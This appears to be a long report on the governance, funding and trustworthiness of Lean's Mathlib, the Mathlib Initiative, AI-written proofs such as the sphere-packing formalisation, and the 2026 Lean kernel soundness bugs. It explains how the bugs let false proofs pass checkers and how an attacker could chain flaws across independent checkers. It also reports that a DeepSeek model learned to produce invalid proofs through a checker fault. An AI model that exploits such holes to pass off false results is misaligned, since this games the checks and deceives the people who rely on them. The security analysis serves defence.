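A change to Mathlib begins as a pull request, a proposal posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone may comment on the mathematics, the style or the generality of the result. Experienced contributors called reviewers can recommend it, and then a maintainer does a final check and accepts it. In *mathlib organization*, Commelin (2022) announced this system when the 25 maintainers were having trouble with the queue of pull requests. He compares maintainers to journal editors. A reviewer's recommendation should nearly settle the decision, but the maintainers are responsible for whatever enters the library.

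According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*, the existing maintainers also invite new ones, and anyone may suggest a name. Terms last two years, and the community expects to renew them unless a maintainer has become inactive or wants to leave. Commelin's plan added an administrative team to decide procedure and settle disagreements. The members of all the teams would elect it every year, with equal votes.

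The number of maintainers has hardly changed since then, with 28 in both January 2025 and June 2026. Commelin expected reviewers to take on more of the load instead, and they have. He named the first nine in September 2022, and there were 49 by the time of Rothgang's *Scaling mathlib* (2025). Of the 4,986 accepted changes that Rothgang counted, 1,659 had a reviewer's approval first, and maintainers handled the other two thirds without that help.

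One maintainer is enough to accept a change, though Commelin asks people to discuss anything controversial first. This is nearly the reverse of the Apache rule, under which a single member could block a significant change but needed two others to pass one. A company with one employee among Mathlib's maintainers could in principle get a change accepted, but it couldn't block one for long, because any of the 27 other maintainers could accept it. The employee would probably not try to let in bad code, since the whole exchange is public and they would have to face the other maintainers afterwards.

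The main problem for most contributors is the wait for review. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* reported a backlog of about 300 pull requests in autumn 2025, with a median wait of around two weeks, and called the review queue the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

### The Mathlib Initiative

Alex Gerko's $5 million for Mathlib pays for the Mathlib Initiative, a programme of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. Renaissance acts as its fiscal host, and the Initiative can stay there indefinitely or become a separate non-profit. Patrick Massot, a Mathlib maintainer and professor at Paris-Saclay, opened the thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025) in the community's chat. There, Oliver Nash, one of the Initiative's managers, described it as "a group of people whose job it is to support Mathlib" and its maintainers. When another user remarked that help with payroll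 and hiring would be nice, Massot replied that it was "100% required", since nobody in the community was competent to do such things or even willing to learn.

Its first-year plan, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, mainly promised a professional editorial team that would get 90% of review rounds answered in under a week. A round starts when an author submits a change, or marks it as ready for another look, and ends at the next response, so each round is timed separately. If a change needed five rounds, and each had an independent 90% chance of an answer within the week, the chance that all five did would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The author's own time doesn't count, and a one-line answer counts as much as a thorough one. The target makes sense if the aim is to stop contributors from giving up, but the team could meet it and still take months over a difficult change.

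The plan had three other objectives: tools to keep Mathlib's many dependent projects on compatible versions, better documentation, and tools for extracting training data for AI. The last has a documented link to the donor, because Renaissance Philanthropy said when it announced the gift that a better Mathlib would offer datasets for future AI tools. Almost any regular user would have asked for the other objectives.

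In November 2025 the Initiative opened a public task list, where anyone can post a request. The staff promise to consider every request, though they may not reply, and they will close some good ones as too far outside their scope. This is a little more than Lean's users have with the FRO, whose staff say they pay attention to the chat. By the following summer, the Initiative employed five maintainers and was helping the FRO incubate Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. None of this measures the speed of reviews, which was the main promise. But the plan commits the Initiative to report quarterly on the median response time, the share of rounds finished within one, two and four weeks, and the length of the queue, so outsiders should be able to check the target against the Initiative's own figures.

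Commelin, who directs the Initiative, wrote at the start that its staff would work hard on the queue but that the maintainers "will remain in charge of the Mathlib library". In September 2025, Chris Hughes, a Lean user, worried that many people would still assume the Initiative ran the library, because it would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name.

A company that wants to work with Mathlib, or a donor who wants to give it money, needs somebody who can sign a contract, and the maintainers are just a group of people with access to a GitHub repository. The partners in the Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* project include "academic and industry groups", and the Mathlib Initiative represents the Mathlib side. The maintainers can refuse changes to Mathlib, but if the Initiative, which has the Mathlib name and employs staff, starts a second library, they have no vote on it.

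The two groups also overlap. Going by the short biographies on the maintainers' page in June 2026, they divide like this:

| Employer | Maintainers | Who |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib Initiative | 5 | Baanen, Chen, Commelin, Nash, Topaz |
| Lean FRO | 3 | Himmel, Miller, Morrison |
| AI companies | 2 | Wieser (Google DeepMind), Kudryashov (Harmonic) |
| Universities and public research institutes only | 18 | Everyone else |

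Ten of the 28 maintainers work for an organisation funded by donations or for a company that sells AI, though the biographies aren't all up to date, and Commelin, Topaz and Miller also have university posts. Five of the ten work for the Initiative, whose initial funding all came from Gerko. The rule that the maintainers stay in charge of Mathlib therefore depends partly on people who would have to enforce it against their own employer.

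The other 18 maintainers are a clear majority, and they would notice. If Gerko's money ran out, the five would presumably still be maintainers but have less time for the work. Work on Mathlib would slow down, but the same people would have the final say. Losing its donors would hurt the FRO much more, because it depends far more on paid staff.

### Sphere packing

The worst dispute over Mathlib's territory so far involved a company that didn't need to donate or hold merge rights to have influence. In 2016 the mathematician Maryna Viazovska proved how to pack equal balls as densely as possible in eight-dimensional space. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalise her proof in Lean. They wanted to understand the result better and to build up definitions and lemmas for others to use, not to settle any doubt about whether it was true. They and a few colleagues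 wrote a blueprint that split the proof into small tasks, and the project opened to volunteers in June 2025.

AI companies got involved that autumn, as the project's leaders recount in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. Harmonic offered its system Aristotle. Math, Inc., a start-up with a system called Gauss, amazed them by filling in 30 gaps, including an integral they had struggled with for months. (In Lean, a gap is marked with the word `sorry`, which lets an unfinished proof compile.) The company submitted some of these results and then went quiet, and the team assumed it had lost interest. At the end of January 2026, the company's chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan for coffee in Pittsburgh and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan thought they should perhaps do dimension 8 first, but Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

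Gauss took five days, starting from the team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of existing code. It brought the total to 80,000 lines, which a later clean-up cut to 60,000. The 24-dimensional proof soon followed. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that this proof was about 120,000 lines long and that Gauss had worked from the published paper alone.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes what happened next. He supervises Hariharan's doctorate, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he was there. Mathlib's maintainers rallied to help the project's leaders respond. One worry was that the company would take all the credit for work that rested on almost two years of planning by other people, most of them early in their careers. The bigger worry was that it would declare the project finished. Avigad calls the formal proof on its own "close to worthless", since the theorem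 was never in doubt and the team's aim was a library. He quotes Matthew Ballard, a maintainer, who called the episode a "drive-by proving".

Massot was angrier. *AI and formalization* (Baez, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he predicted that AI companies, "and especially MathInc", would bomb the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland that will never be able to sustain life again". He advised young people to work on less shiny projects that companies are less likely to destroy.

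Poiroux replied for Math, Inc. in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. He said the company was very small and couldn't improve its system and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, so it concentrated on the system. It then tried Viazovska's proof as a test and was surprised to get a complete formalisation. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, and he promised more care in future. The company also agreed to a joint announcement, and Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) names the human team and credits its blueprint and code. Hariharan told the magazine that his team had planned to give part of the work to a student for an undergraduate thesis.

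The company was helpful about some things and closed about others. In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan (2026) opened on the day of the announcement, Chris Birkbeck of the sphere-packing team mentioned that the clean-up had removed a general result that Mathlib would eventually want. Poiroux restored it within the hour. When the maintainer Eric Wieser asked for a version history that would separate Gauss's work from Poiroux's own, Poiroux identified the version Gauss had started from and said he couldn't share anything more. Wieser works on a rival system at Google DeepMind, which may have made the company more guarded, but any maintainer would want to know this before accepting 40,000 lines from someone they didn't know.

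### Why the proof couldn't simply go in

Lean had checked the proof, so it was correct, but almost none of it was in a form that others could use. Gauss would write one proof that ran for hundreds of lines, and elsewhere it would prove separately that 4 = 2 + 2. It also proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already had. Birkbeck asked another AI system to list the new definitions and got 161, mostly trivial ones. One defined the width of a cusp, a notion from the theory of modular forms. It applied only to groups of two-by-two matrices with whole-number entries, while Mathlib's definition also covers matrices with real entries. Everything Gauss had proved about its version would be useless to somebody who needed the general one.

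Hariharan and colleagues, who by then included Poiroux, report that producing the proof was easier than cleaning it up from 80,000 lines to 60,000. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis calls the remaining work "canonization", a term he takes from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich. It means turning a one-off proof into general, reusable library mathematics, which is slow and often changes the definitions and sometimes the theorem. Bessis argues that Math, Inc. took the prize for being first and left no reward for whoever does the canonization.

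A company can steer a shared library without paying for it. Mathlib's contributors are mostly academics who work on it partly for credit, which goes to the first complete proof. If a company can prove any famous theorem first, that changes which projects a sensible student will take on. Massot's advice to avoid shiny projects is an early sign of this. The maintainers kept all their powers, including the power to refuse pull requests, but these were little use here because maintainers can't make anyone write better ones.

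How bad this is depends on whether people will still do the cleaning. Some were never very upset. In September 2025 Math, Inc. had used Gauss to formalise a strong form of the prime number theorem while a human team led by Kontorovich and Terence Tao was still working on it. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a thread that Poiroux (2025) opened, a user asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, how he would feel if the company scooped him on that. He replied, "I would be elated!" Anthropic has since scooped him. But Buzzard is an established professor at Imperial College London, while the sphere-packing team was largely students. Hostility also remains. *This year's NASEM meeting*, on the blog Silicon Reckoner, compares Han's invitation to a later meeting on mathematical knowledge to the FBI inviting Al Capone to discuss policing.

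Public and charitable money also supported the company's side. Poiroux says DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the development of Gauss. He and Viazovska also thank the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs with money from Gerko's firm XTX Markets, for supporting research on automatic formalisation at their university in Lausanne. Renaissance Philanthropy says the fund totalled $31.5 million after its second round, more than six times Gerko's gift to Mathlib. The first round paid for 29 projects, including some that formalise research papers and others that connect Lean to other mathematical software. Gerko and his firm are therefore helping to pay both for software that writes Lean and for the people who have to read its output, with much more of the money going to the software.

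### More submissions than reviewers

The strain also comes from ordinary pull requests. The Lean community's *Maintainers page*, which lists changes awaiting attention, included a typical one in May 2026. A new contributor wanted to add 151 lines about piecewise linear functions, as a first step towards methods for solving differential equations numerically. Aristotle had produced the first proof, and the contributor had tidied it with Anthropic's Claude Code. The page marked the pull request "LLM-generated". At least six people had discussed it, several of them maintainers. A reviewer had recommended it, but the contributor still had more changes to make. The contributor was also unsure whether such methods belong in Mathlib and asked for advice.

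Lean had already checked that the proof was right, so those people were there to settle questions that the kernel can't, such as whether the result belongs in the library and whether it is general enough. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but these questions take about as much work to answer as before. The 40,000 lines that Gauss added to the sphere-packing project would make about 265 pieces of 151 lines each, nearly enough to double the backlog of 300.

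thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, describes a growing pile of open pull requests to which AI tools contribute, but found no statistics over time, only maintainers' reports of more spam. That makes it hard to separate AI's share from the growth that Mathlib would have had anyway. The waiting time was long before AI could write much Lean, as Commelin's complaint of 2022 shows.

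Buzzard (2026) made the case for a different answer in *sloplib*, a thread he opened in February 2026. He imagined a copy of Mathlib where AI systems could add whatever they could prove and would maintain the results themselves. The code would be dreadful, with proofs ten times too long and definitions that nobody had thought through. But the library would grow fast, which matters because AI can only attack a problem in Lean if the problem can be stated in Lean. AI was already solving some of Paul Erdős's problems, whose statements use simple notions, but it couldn't work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, because Mathlib didn't yet have the definitions. Buzzard wasn't proposing to build this library. He said that most maintainers seemed horrified by the idea and that he couldn't find a coherent argument for why, so he asked for one.

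Several people replied. Joseph Myers pointed out that bad style compounds. If each proof is ten times too long and rests on ten times too many lemmas, which in turn rest on ten times too many others, the whole becomes a thousand times too long. Anne Baanen, now on the Initiative's staff, noted that compiling Mathlib already kept ten donated machines busy. Bryan Wang doubted that AI companies would share a library as nicely as people do, particularly with a big prize in sight. He expected each company to keep a private copy, and thought this was more or less happening already. Birkbeck feared for Mathlib itself, because people get little recognition for tidying up a theorem that a machine has already proved.

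Wang also worried that such a library would become too big for an ordinary mathematician's computer, and he was right within the year. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than six times the size of Mathlib and too big for Buzzard's own machine. The objection about cost now looks weaker, since companies have shown that they will pay for proofs of this size when the theorem is famous. It is still unclear whether they will pay to keep those proofs working with new versions of Lean for ten years.

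Commelin and Kim Morrison of the FRO had already drafted rules for such a library, called "merely-true", in late 2025. Any identifiable person, laboratory or company could contribute. Nobody would review submissions, and a program would accept every one that compiled without gaps or new axioms. Anyone could rewrite or delete anyone else's work. With each new version of Lean, the managers would delete any files that no longer compiled and hope that somebody's AI would repair and restore them. In February 2026 Morrison said they had never launched the library.

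Under those rules, whoever has the most computing power writes most of the library. That might be fine for training data, one of the stated uses, but it would be a poor basis for definitions that other people have to trust, because a definition can compile and still be wrong. thequantummilkman raises a more practical doubt, that start-ups selling AI provers want full credit for their results and may prefer to keep them in-house. Tau Ceti, which the FRO and the Initiative launched a few months later, is stricter because it reviews what goes in.

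Myers suggested the more mundane remedy of using AI to review Mathlib's pull requests, guided by detailed written instructions like those Linux kernel developers have produced for AI review of their own code. The AI would handle the mechanical part of reviewing and leave the judgement to the maintainers. This wouldn't require a second library or any company's goodwill, though somebody would have to pay for the AI.

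### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026 a group of 16 mathematicians and scholars of mathematics raised the same worry about research as a whole. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) lists five threats from AI, the fifth of which is to the field's autonomy. As technology companies get more involved, the group argues, researchers may come to favour questions that AI can handle over those that experts would have chosen for their deeper significance. University budgets are tight, so mathematicians will work with companies on unequal terms. The group also points out that mathematicians have a say in public policy on research but no comparable role in companies' decisions. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 people have signed it.

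Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* puts the concern more bluntly, saying that companies may pick questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics. The sphere-packing case fits this only in part. Math, Inc. did use the proof to test its system, but mathematicians had already chosen it for their own reasons. The same is true of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann Hypothesis, both well-known problems. These cases suggest that companies have mostly taken questions mathematicians already considered important and worked on the parts that make news. They skip the definitions and lemmas that others could build on, which Hariharan's team cared about. Choosing questions independently of the companies wouldn't by itself get that work done.

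The declaration is a warning, and its signatories haven't measured how far research has shifted. Its main funding proposal is that professional societies and charitable funders support public laboratories for automated mathematics that are administratively and financially independent of industry. It also asks governments to fund public computing. Such a laboratory could do the canonisation for Mathlib that companies and ambitious students have little reason to do. The closest existing equivalent is the Initiative, which depends on a gift from one financier.

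### CSLib

CSLib, which its founders hope will do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, gave companies a formal role from the start. The Lean FRO dates CSLib's announcement to August 2025. Amazon and Google DeepMind were early backers, and both have employees on the steering group that sets the library's direction. The group's first six members were Clark Barrett of Stanford University, Swarat Chaudhuri and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, Jim Grundy and Leonardo de Moura, who both work for Amazon, and Fabrizio Montesi of the University of Southern Denmark. The two companies therefore employ at least four of the six, although Chaudhuri is also a professor in Texas.

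Mathlib has no such group. Its direction depends roughly on what people choose to submit and what the maintainers will accept, so a company can only influence it from outside. CSLib has two stated priorities. The first is to formalise the standard material of a computer science degree, such as algorithms, models of computation and the meaning of programs. The second is to build tools for proving that real code is correct, including code written by AI. Both would suit any university, but the second is also what a company with a lot of software to verify would ask for, and at CSLib the company can make that request in a meeting.

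CSLib's day-to-day review looks more like Mathlib's. Maintainers check each pull request and decide whether to merge it, and the lead maintainer, Montesi, is an academic. The companies' formal influence is therefore over the agenda, while people outside the companies do much of the judging of individual definitions. CSLib is at least open about this, since anyone can read the list of names. The sphere-packing team, by contrast, learned what Math, Inc. was doing only over coffee in Pittsburgh.

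Judging definitions is harder in computer science than in most of mathematics. Chris Henson, a CSLib maintainer, said in the discussion of Buzzard's idea that when he knows AI was involved in writing a definition, he spends a lot of effort checking that it matches the informal notion. Buzzard thought such checks wouldn't take long. Henson suspected they disagreed because he himself mostly reads computer science. Another user, Shreyas Srinivas, had noticed several large AI formalisations in theoretical computer science that didn't quite prove what they claimed on paper because their definitions were too specialised.

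Running time is a good example of the difficulty. A function in Lean is a mathematical object with no built-in number of steps, so a library has to define what counts as one. If it counts only the steps that the programmer has marked, someone who forgets to mark the comparisons in a sorting program can prove that it sorts a million items in zero steps. The kernel and every independent checker will accept the proof. Only a reviewer who reads the definition will catch the mistake, and if the program belongs to one of the sponsors, it would be better if the reviewer didn't work for that sponsor.

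## The Lean kernel bugs of 2026: who pays for checking the checker

In the sorting example, the kernel works correctly and the mistake is in a definition. In the summer of 2026, people began to find mistakes in the Lean kernel itself. OpenAI reported more of them than anyone else, while it was also publishing proofs to be checked by the same kernel.

### From 22 July to 14 September

Patrick Hulin found the first of these soundness bugs with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes for the version that fixed it on 22 July. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel. Metaprograms, which people write to extend Lean, run this way while Lean compiles a file. A hostile metaprogram already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug was embarrassing but didn't let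 attackers do anything new.

The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and it also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and de Moura writes that the team posted a fix an hour later. The fault was in the handling of inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers, for example, are built from 0 and successor. When one inductive type sits inside another, the kernel makes a helper type, and at that stage it dropped some arguments before checking them. The cause was this missing check in the code, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

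Kumar also had a commercial interest. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong signed by Max and Thomas, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of his company's launch. The company uses Candle, a different proof checker, which he co-wrote and which comes with a proof of its own correctness.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search for more bugs, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve fixes and extra checks: the two July repairs, six fixes for mistakes found in this search, and four changes that harden the kernel further. Selsam reported three more soundness bugs, found with OpenAI's internal models, and the team fixed them in September (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026).

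| Release with the fix | Fault | Part of Lean | Found by | Did nanoda accept the bad proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | Kernel | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested types | Kernel | Kumar, with AI help | Yes, in a version a week old |
| 10 August | Two soundness bugs and one possible one | Kernel | Selsam | No |
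| 10 August | One soundness bug | Module system | Selsam | No |
| 14 September | Answers that depended on earlier questions | Kernel | Selsam | No |
| 14 September | A test that returned "no" when it should have rejected the input | Kernel | Selsam | Yes |
| 14 September | A counter that could overflow | Runtime, which manages memory | Selsam | No |
| 14 September | Two versions of a text function that disagreed | Compiled code | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Not a kernel matter |

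*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the bug in the last row. When asked for a one-byte slice of a text at an extremely distant position, Lean's compiled code returned the whole text, although the slice is empty by Lean's logical definition. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that in a few lines. The trick works only if the proof relies on compiled code for a step, and Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom to anyone who checks which axioms the proof uses.

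### How comparator and nanoda work

If you write a proof honestly, the double tick in Lean's editor is enough to check it. Somebody else's proof needs more care. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious and recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, had asked for an official tool of this kind in May 2025 and gave an example of why the kernel isn't enough. If a file contains a line that makes the plus sign on natural numbers mean multiplication, Lean will accept a theorem that reads 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, because 1 × 0 is 0. But the usual commands for inspecting a theorem also show 1 + 0 = 0, and a reader will assume the plus sign means addition.

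Comparator takes two files. The "challenge" contains the statement, written by somebody the user trusts, and the "solution" contains the proof from outside. It then goes through these steps:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't alter the trusted files.
2. It exports both as plain lists of definitions, statements and proofs, with no code that could run.
3. It checks that the solution's theorem is exactly the one in the challenge, including what the symbols mean. Rute's false sum fails here.
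4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fails here.

The official kernel then rechecks the exported proof, separately from any metaprogram that came with it, and the user can have nanoda check it as well. Nanoda reads the exported list from the top. For each entry, it checks that everything the entry mentions has already passed, works out what the proof establishes, and compares that with the stated theorem. For 2 + 2 = 4, it would unfold the definitions until both sides agree. The official kernel does the same job in C++. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately in Rust, so a bug in one may not be in the other.

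Comparator stopped the bug of 22 July because the hostile metaprogram never ran alongside the kernel. It didn't stop the Collatz bug, because the bad definition survived the export and the kernel accepted it again.

### Why a deliberate search beats two checkers

In his January 2026 slides, de Moura argued that when several kernels accept the same proof, they are very unlikely to share a bug that makes them all accept it wrongly. Suppose each of two kernels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a given bad proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million.

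One in a million is a fair estimate of the chance that a bad proof passes both checkers when someone makes an honest mistake and submits it once, but an AI system can keep trying. After a million independent attempts, the chance that at least one bad proof passes both is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. After three million, it is about 95%.

A sensible attacker would look for a flaw in each checker separately, which takes about 1,000 attempts per checker on average, and then write a single proof that uses both flaws. If the flaws can be combined, the search takes about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. A third checker adds another 1,000 attempts, rather than multiplying the total by 1,000 as independence would suggest. The attack works even if the checkers' errors are fully independent, because the attacker chooses the proof after finding the flaws.

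Kumar's proof exploited one bug in the Lean kernel and another in nanoda. The kernel never inspected a certain expression. Nanoda did, but it failed to check one of the names inside, so the proof used an expression there that nanoda would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was only a week old when the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

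The errors aren't independent anyway. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had ported that part from the official code. Of the six definite soundness bugs in the kernel proper listed in the table, nanoda is known to have shared one, from September. If one flaw in six were shared, the chance of both checkers failing on the same bad proof would be closer to 1 in 6,000 than 1 in a million. Six bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, and researchers were deliberately looking for them, but assuming independence looks very optimistic.

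Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival system Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion, writing on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it has broken down too. Selsam's results partly counter this, since nanoda rejected everything in the first batch and one of the two kernel exploits in the second. But a researcher was trying those bugs on both programs, and nobody had been using them to pass off a false theorem. In the one public case, nanoda helped only people who had updated it within the past week.

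*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), a paper on what proofs of safety can guarantee, points out that the soundness of a kernel is itself a claim about a program. Testing can refute that claim by finding one contradiction the kernel accepts, but no number of correct answers can prove it. The paper gives three ways of dealing with this: rechecking proofs with an independent program, keeping the kernel small enough for people to read, or proving the kernel correct in some further theory.

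Con-leche, one of the kernels that now come with Lean, has a proof that anything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming slips like the one in July, but not faults in the compiler or the runtime, and the overflowing counter was a runtime fault. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A runtime fault would now have to exist in both languages to make both programs accept a false proof. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which is slightly circular, but a bug in the official kernel would do harm only if con-leche's proof happened to depend on it.

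### Who wrote the checkers and who paid

Companies paid for much of the bug hunting, but for reasons that don't lead a company to maintain a checker for ten years. Kumar had a launch to publicise. Trail of Bits sells code audits and ends its post by inviting customers to get in touch. OpenAI relies on Lean for its mathematics.

Individuals wrote the two older checkers. Bailey wrote nanoda, and Carneiro has worked on lean4lean for several years with help from others in the Lean community. De Moura credits both men in his postmortem and names no sponsor for either. Comparator belongs to the FRO, but Rob Lewis and the user GasStationManager had already built working forerunners, which Rute cited as evidence that people needed an official tool. The FRO also runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a public competition in which anyone can enter a kernel. The rankings include speed, the share of test proofs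 that a kernel judges correctly, and the number of days since it was last found to be unsound. The arena had 36 checkers by December 2026.

Con-leche grew out of work that Breitner began while on leave in July. He was "really bad at not working", he writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026), and having no assignment encouraged him to try riskier ideas. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, he asked Anthropic's Claude to build a checker that would justify its every step in set theory. That version was too slow and he dropped it after some weeks, but part of it became a separate tool that led towards con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and by mid-October it was part of Lean.

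The FRO's payroll thus supports comparator, the Arena and Breitner's job, but no donor asked for con-leche, and work on it began before the FRO had published a plan that could have included it. Con-leche also shows that this kind of work can be done faster. Carneiro had been verifying lean4lean for years, and in October de Moura still expected it to take a few more months. One expert using a strong AI model finished con-leche, a different verified checker, in under three months.

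### From January's plans to August's roadmap

In a January talk, de Moura presented Lean's trustworthiness as something the FRO would equip other people to check. The slogan on his slide was "Don't trust us. Verify." He hoped that writing a Lean kernel would become a standard exercise in university courses, and he ended by inviting the audience to build one. His slide of goals for 2026 listed eight items, including the standard library, proof automation and the compiler, but none was about kernels or checkers.

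By August, the Lean FRO's roadmap had a section on trust, second only to the interface work. The FRO plans to make external checking a routine step for every user, with a single command for rechecking a project, comparator included in the normal installation, and support for people who write new kernels. It also plans a mode in which the ordinary build skips the kernel, so that nobody mistakes a successful build for a validated proof. The rechecking command came out in October and runs in a sandbox by default.

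Users without money had long wanted some of this. Comparator, which existed eight months after Rute made his request, does much of what he had asked for. The July bug seems to have made the work urgent. On the day of the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) already promised investment in more testing and more independent checkers. The false proof that people were sharing on social media explains the timing better than Amazon's gift that month does, though a link to the gift is plausible because Amazon's product claims depend on the kernel.

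Lean also lacked some ordinary security practices. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory sent to a security mailing list on 2 August, Brossard (2026) pointed out that Lean had no security policy and hadn't enabled GitHub's private reporting, so a stranger who found a bug had no obvious way to report it privately. The Collatz bug got an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 20 August (VulnCheck, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, 2026). Somebody has to handle such reports, and a donor wouldn't naturally seek credit for funding that work.

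### Help from the companies being judged

The August roadmap also promises to work with "AI research teams that have access to next-generation models", but doesn't name the teams or give any terms. OpenAI is the obvious example, and its help has been very valuable. Selsam reported at least six soundness bugs in about two months, for an organisation that doesn't list OpenAI as a donor. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening", because AIs are so good at exploiting kernels. If he is right, somebody with a strong model will find the next bug, and it is much better if they report it.

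But OpenAI also needs Lean to accept its proofs. It announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September with the full statement in Lean, as Computational Complexity reported, and the version of Lean that fixed Selsam's last three bugs came out six days later. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of which included some Lean code, by Xena's count.

Anthropic is in a similar position through con-leche. Claude wrote that checker, and a month after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities used it to certify Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). Con-leche and comparator, both from the FRO, were the two tools that matched the theorem against Mathlib's statement. Even Sutherland, checking from outside at MIT,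 ran his tests with Claude Code. The verdict doesn't depend on any of this, because two older checkers with no connection to Anthropic also accepted the proof: lean4lean and nanoda, which took less than half an hour.

A company that finds a bug first could keep it secret and get Lean to accept a proof of any statement until someone else found the bug. Using this on a famous theorem would be reckless, because the exported proof stays public and anyone can rerun it once the bug is fixed. In the LessWrong post, Thomas, who works at the Mathlib Initiative, argues that experts can take their time examining the exported file because it can't run code or hide anything, and that bad definitions are usually easy to spot. For instance, Lean rejects the one in the Collatz proof when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source. Thomas has bet $256 against Max, who expects that within a year a flawed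 AI proof of a significant result will pass comparator and then survive 48 hours of expert scrutiny.

A company seems more likely to stop helping, or to help with only one checker. A bug in nanoda matters as much as one in the official kernel if people rely on the two together, but the roadmap's promise leaves open whether Bailey would get the same access to unreleased models as the FRO. A simple written agreement could cover both this access and a deadline for reporting.

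The companies have a selfish reason to keep reporting bugs. Many of them train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and if the checking has a hole, the model learns to exploit it. In Rute's thread, GasStationManager argued that this had already happened in 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek learned to produce invalid proofs through a fault outside the kernel. Max wonders whether OpenAI came across some of its kernel bugs in the same way. But the release notes attribute their discovery to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search, and Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

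AI companies are setting the FRO's next task by producing very large proofs. De Moura writes that the current method of rechecking proofs with external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. One repository has passed 50 million lines, and people in the community are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The FRO is working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Mathematicians with ordinary computers need this as much as anyone, since otherwise only the companies that can afford to write such proofs will be able to check them. Max and Thomas ask these companies to pay the people who maintain the kernel and the verified checkers, arguing that multi-million-dollar training runs depend on these tools.

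## Coq, now Rocq: a public research institute and a paying consortium

Rocq is older than Lean, and its kernel maintainers have mostly been on public salaries. The program began in 1984 at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. Its developers called it Coq until 2025, when they renamed it after its birthplace, Rocquencourt. Sozeau (2024) had announced the change in *Coq Development Team Session*. Since 2018 users have also been able to pay into a consortium. Their money pays for engineers' time but doesn't give them a vote on what goes into Rocq.

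### Forty years of public salaries

The first version was a prototype for testing the logic in Thierry Coquand's doctoral thesis. Coquand and Gérard Huet froze version 1.10 on 22 December 1984, according to the history in Coq's manual, and Coquand defended the thesis, with examples checked in that version, on 31 January 1985. Christine Paulin arrived as an intern soon afterwards. She later wrote the part of Coq that extracts programs from proofs. For example, it can extract a sorting program from a proof that every list has a sorted version. In much of the early development, a new idea in logic was followed by a new version of the software and a paper.

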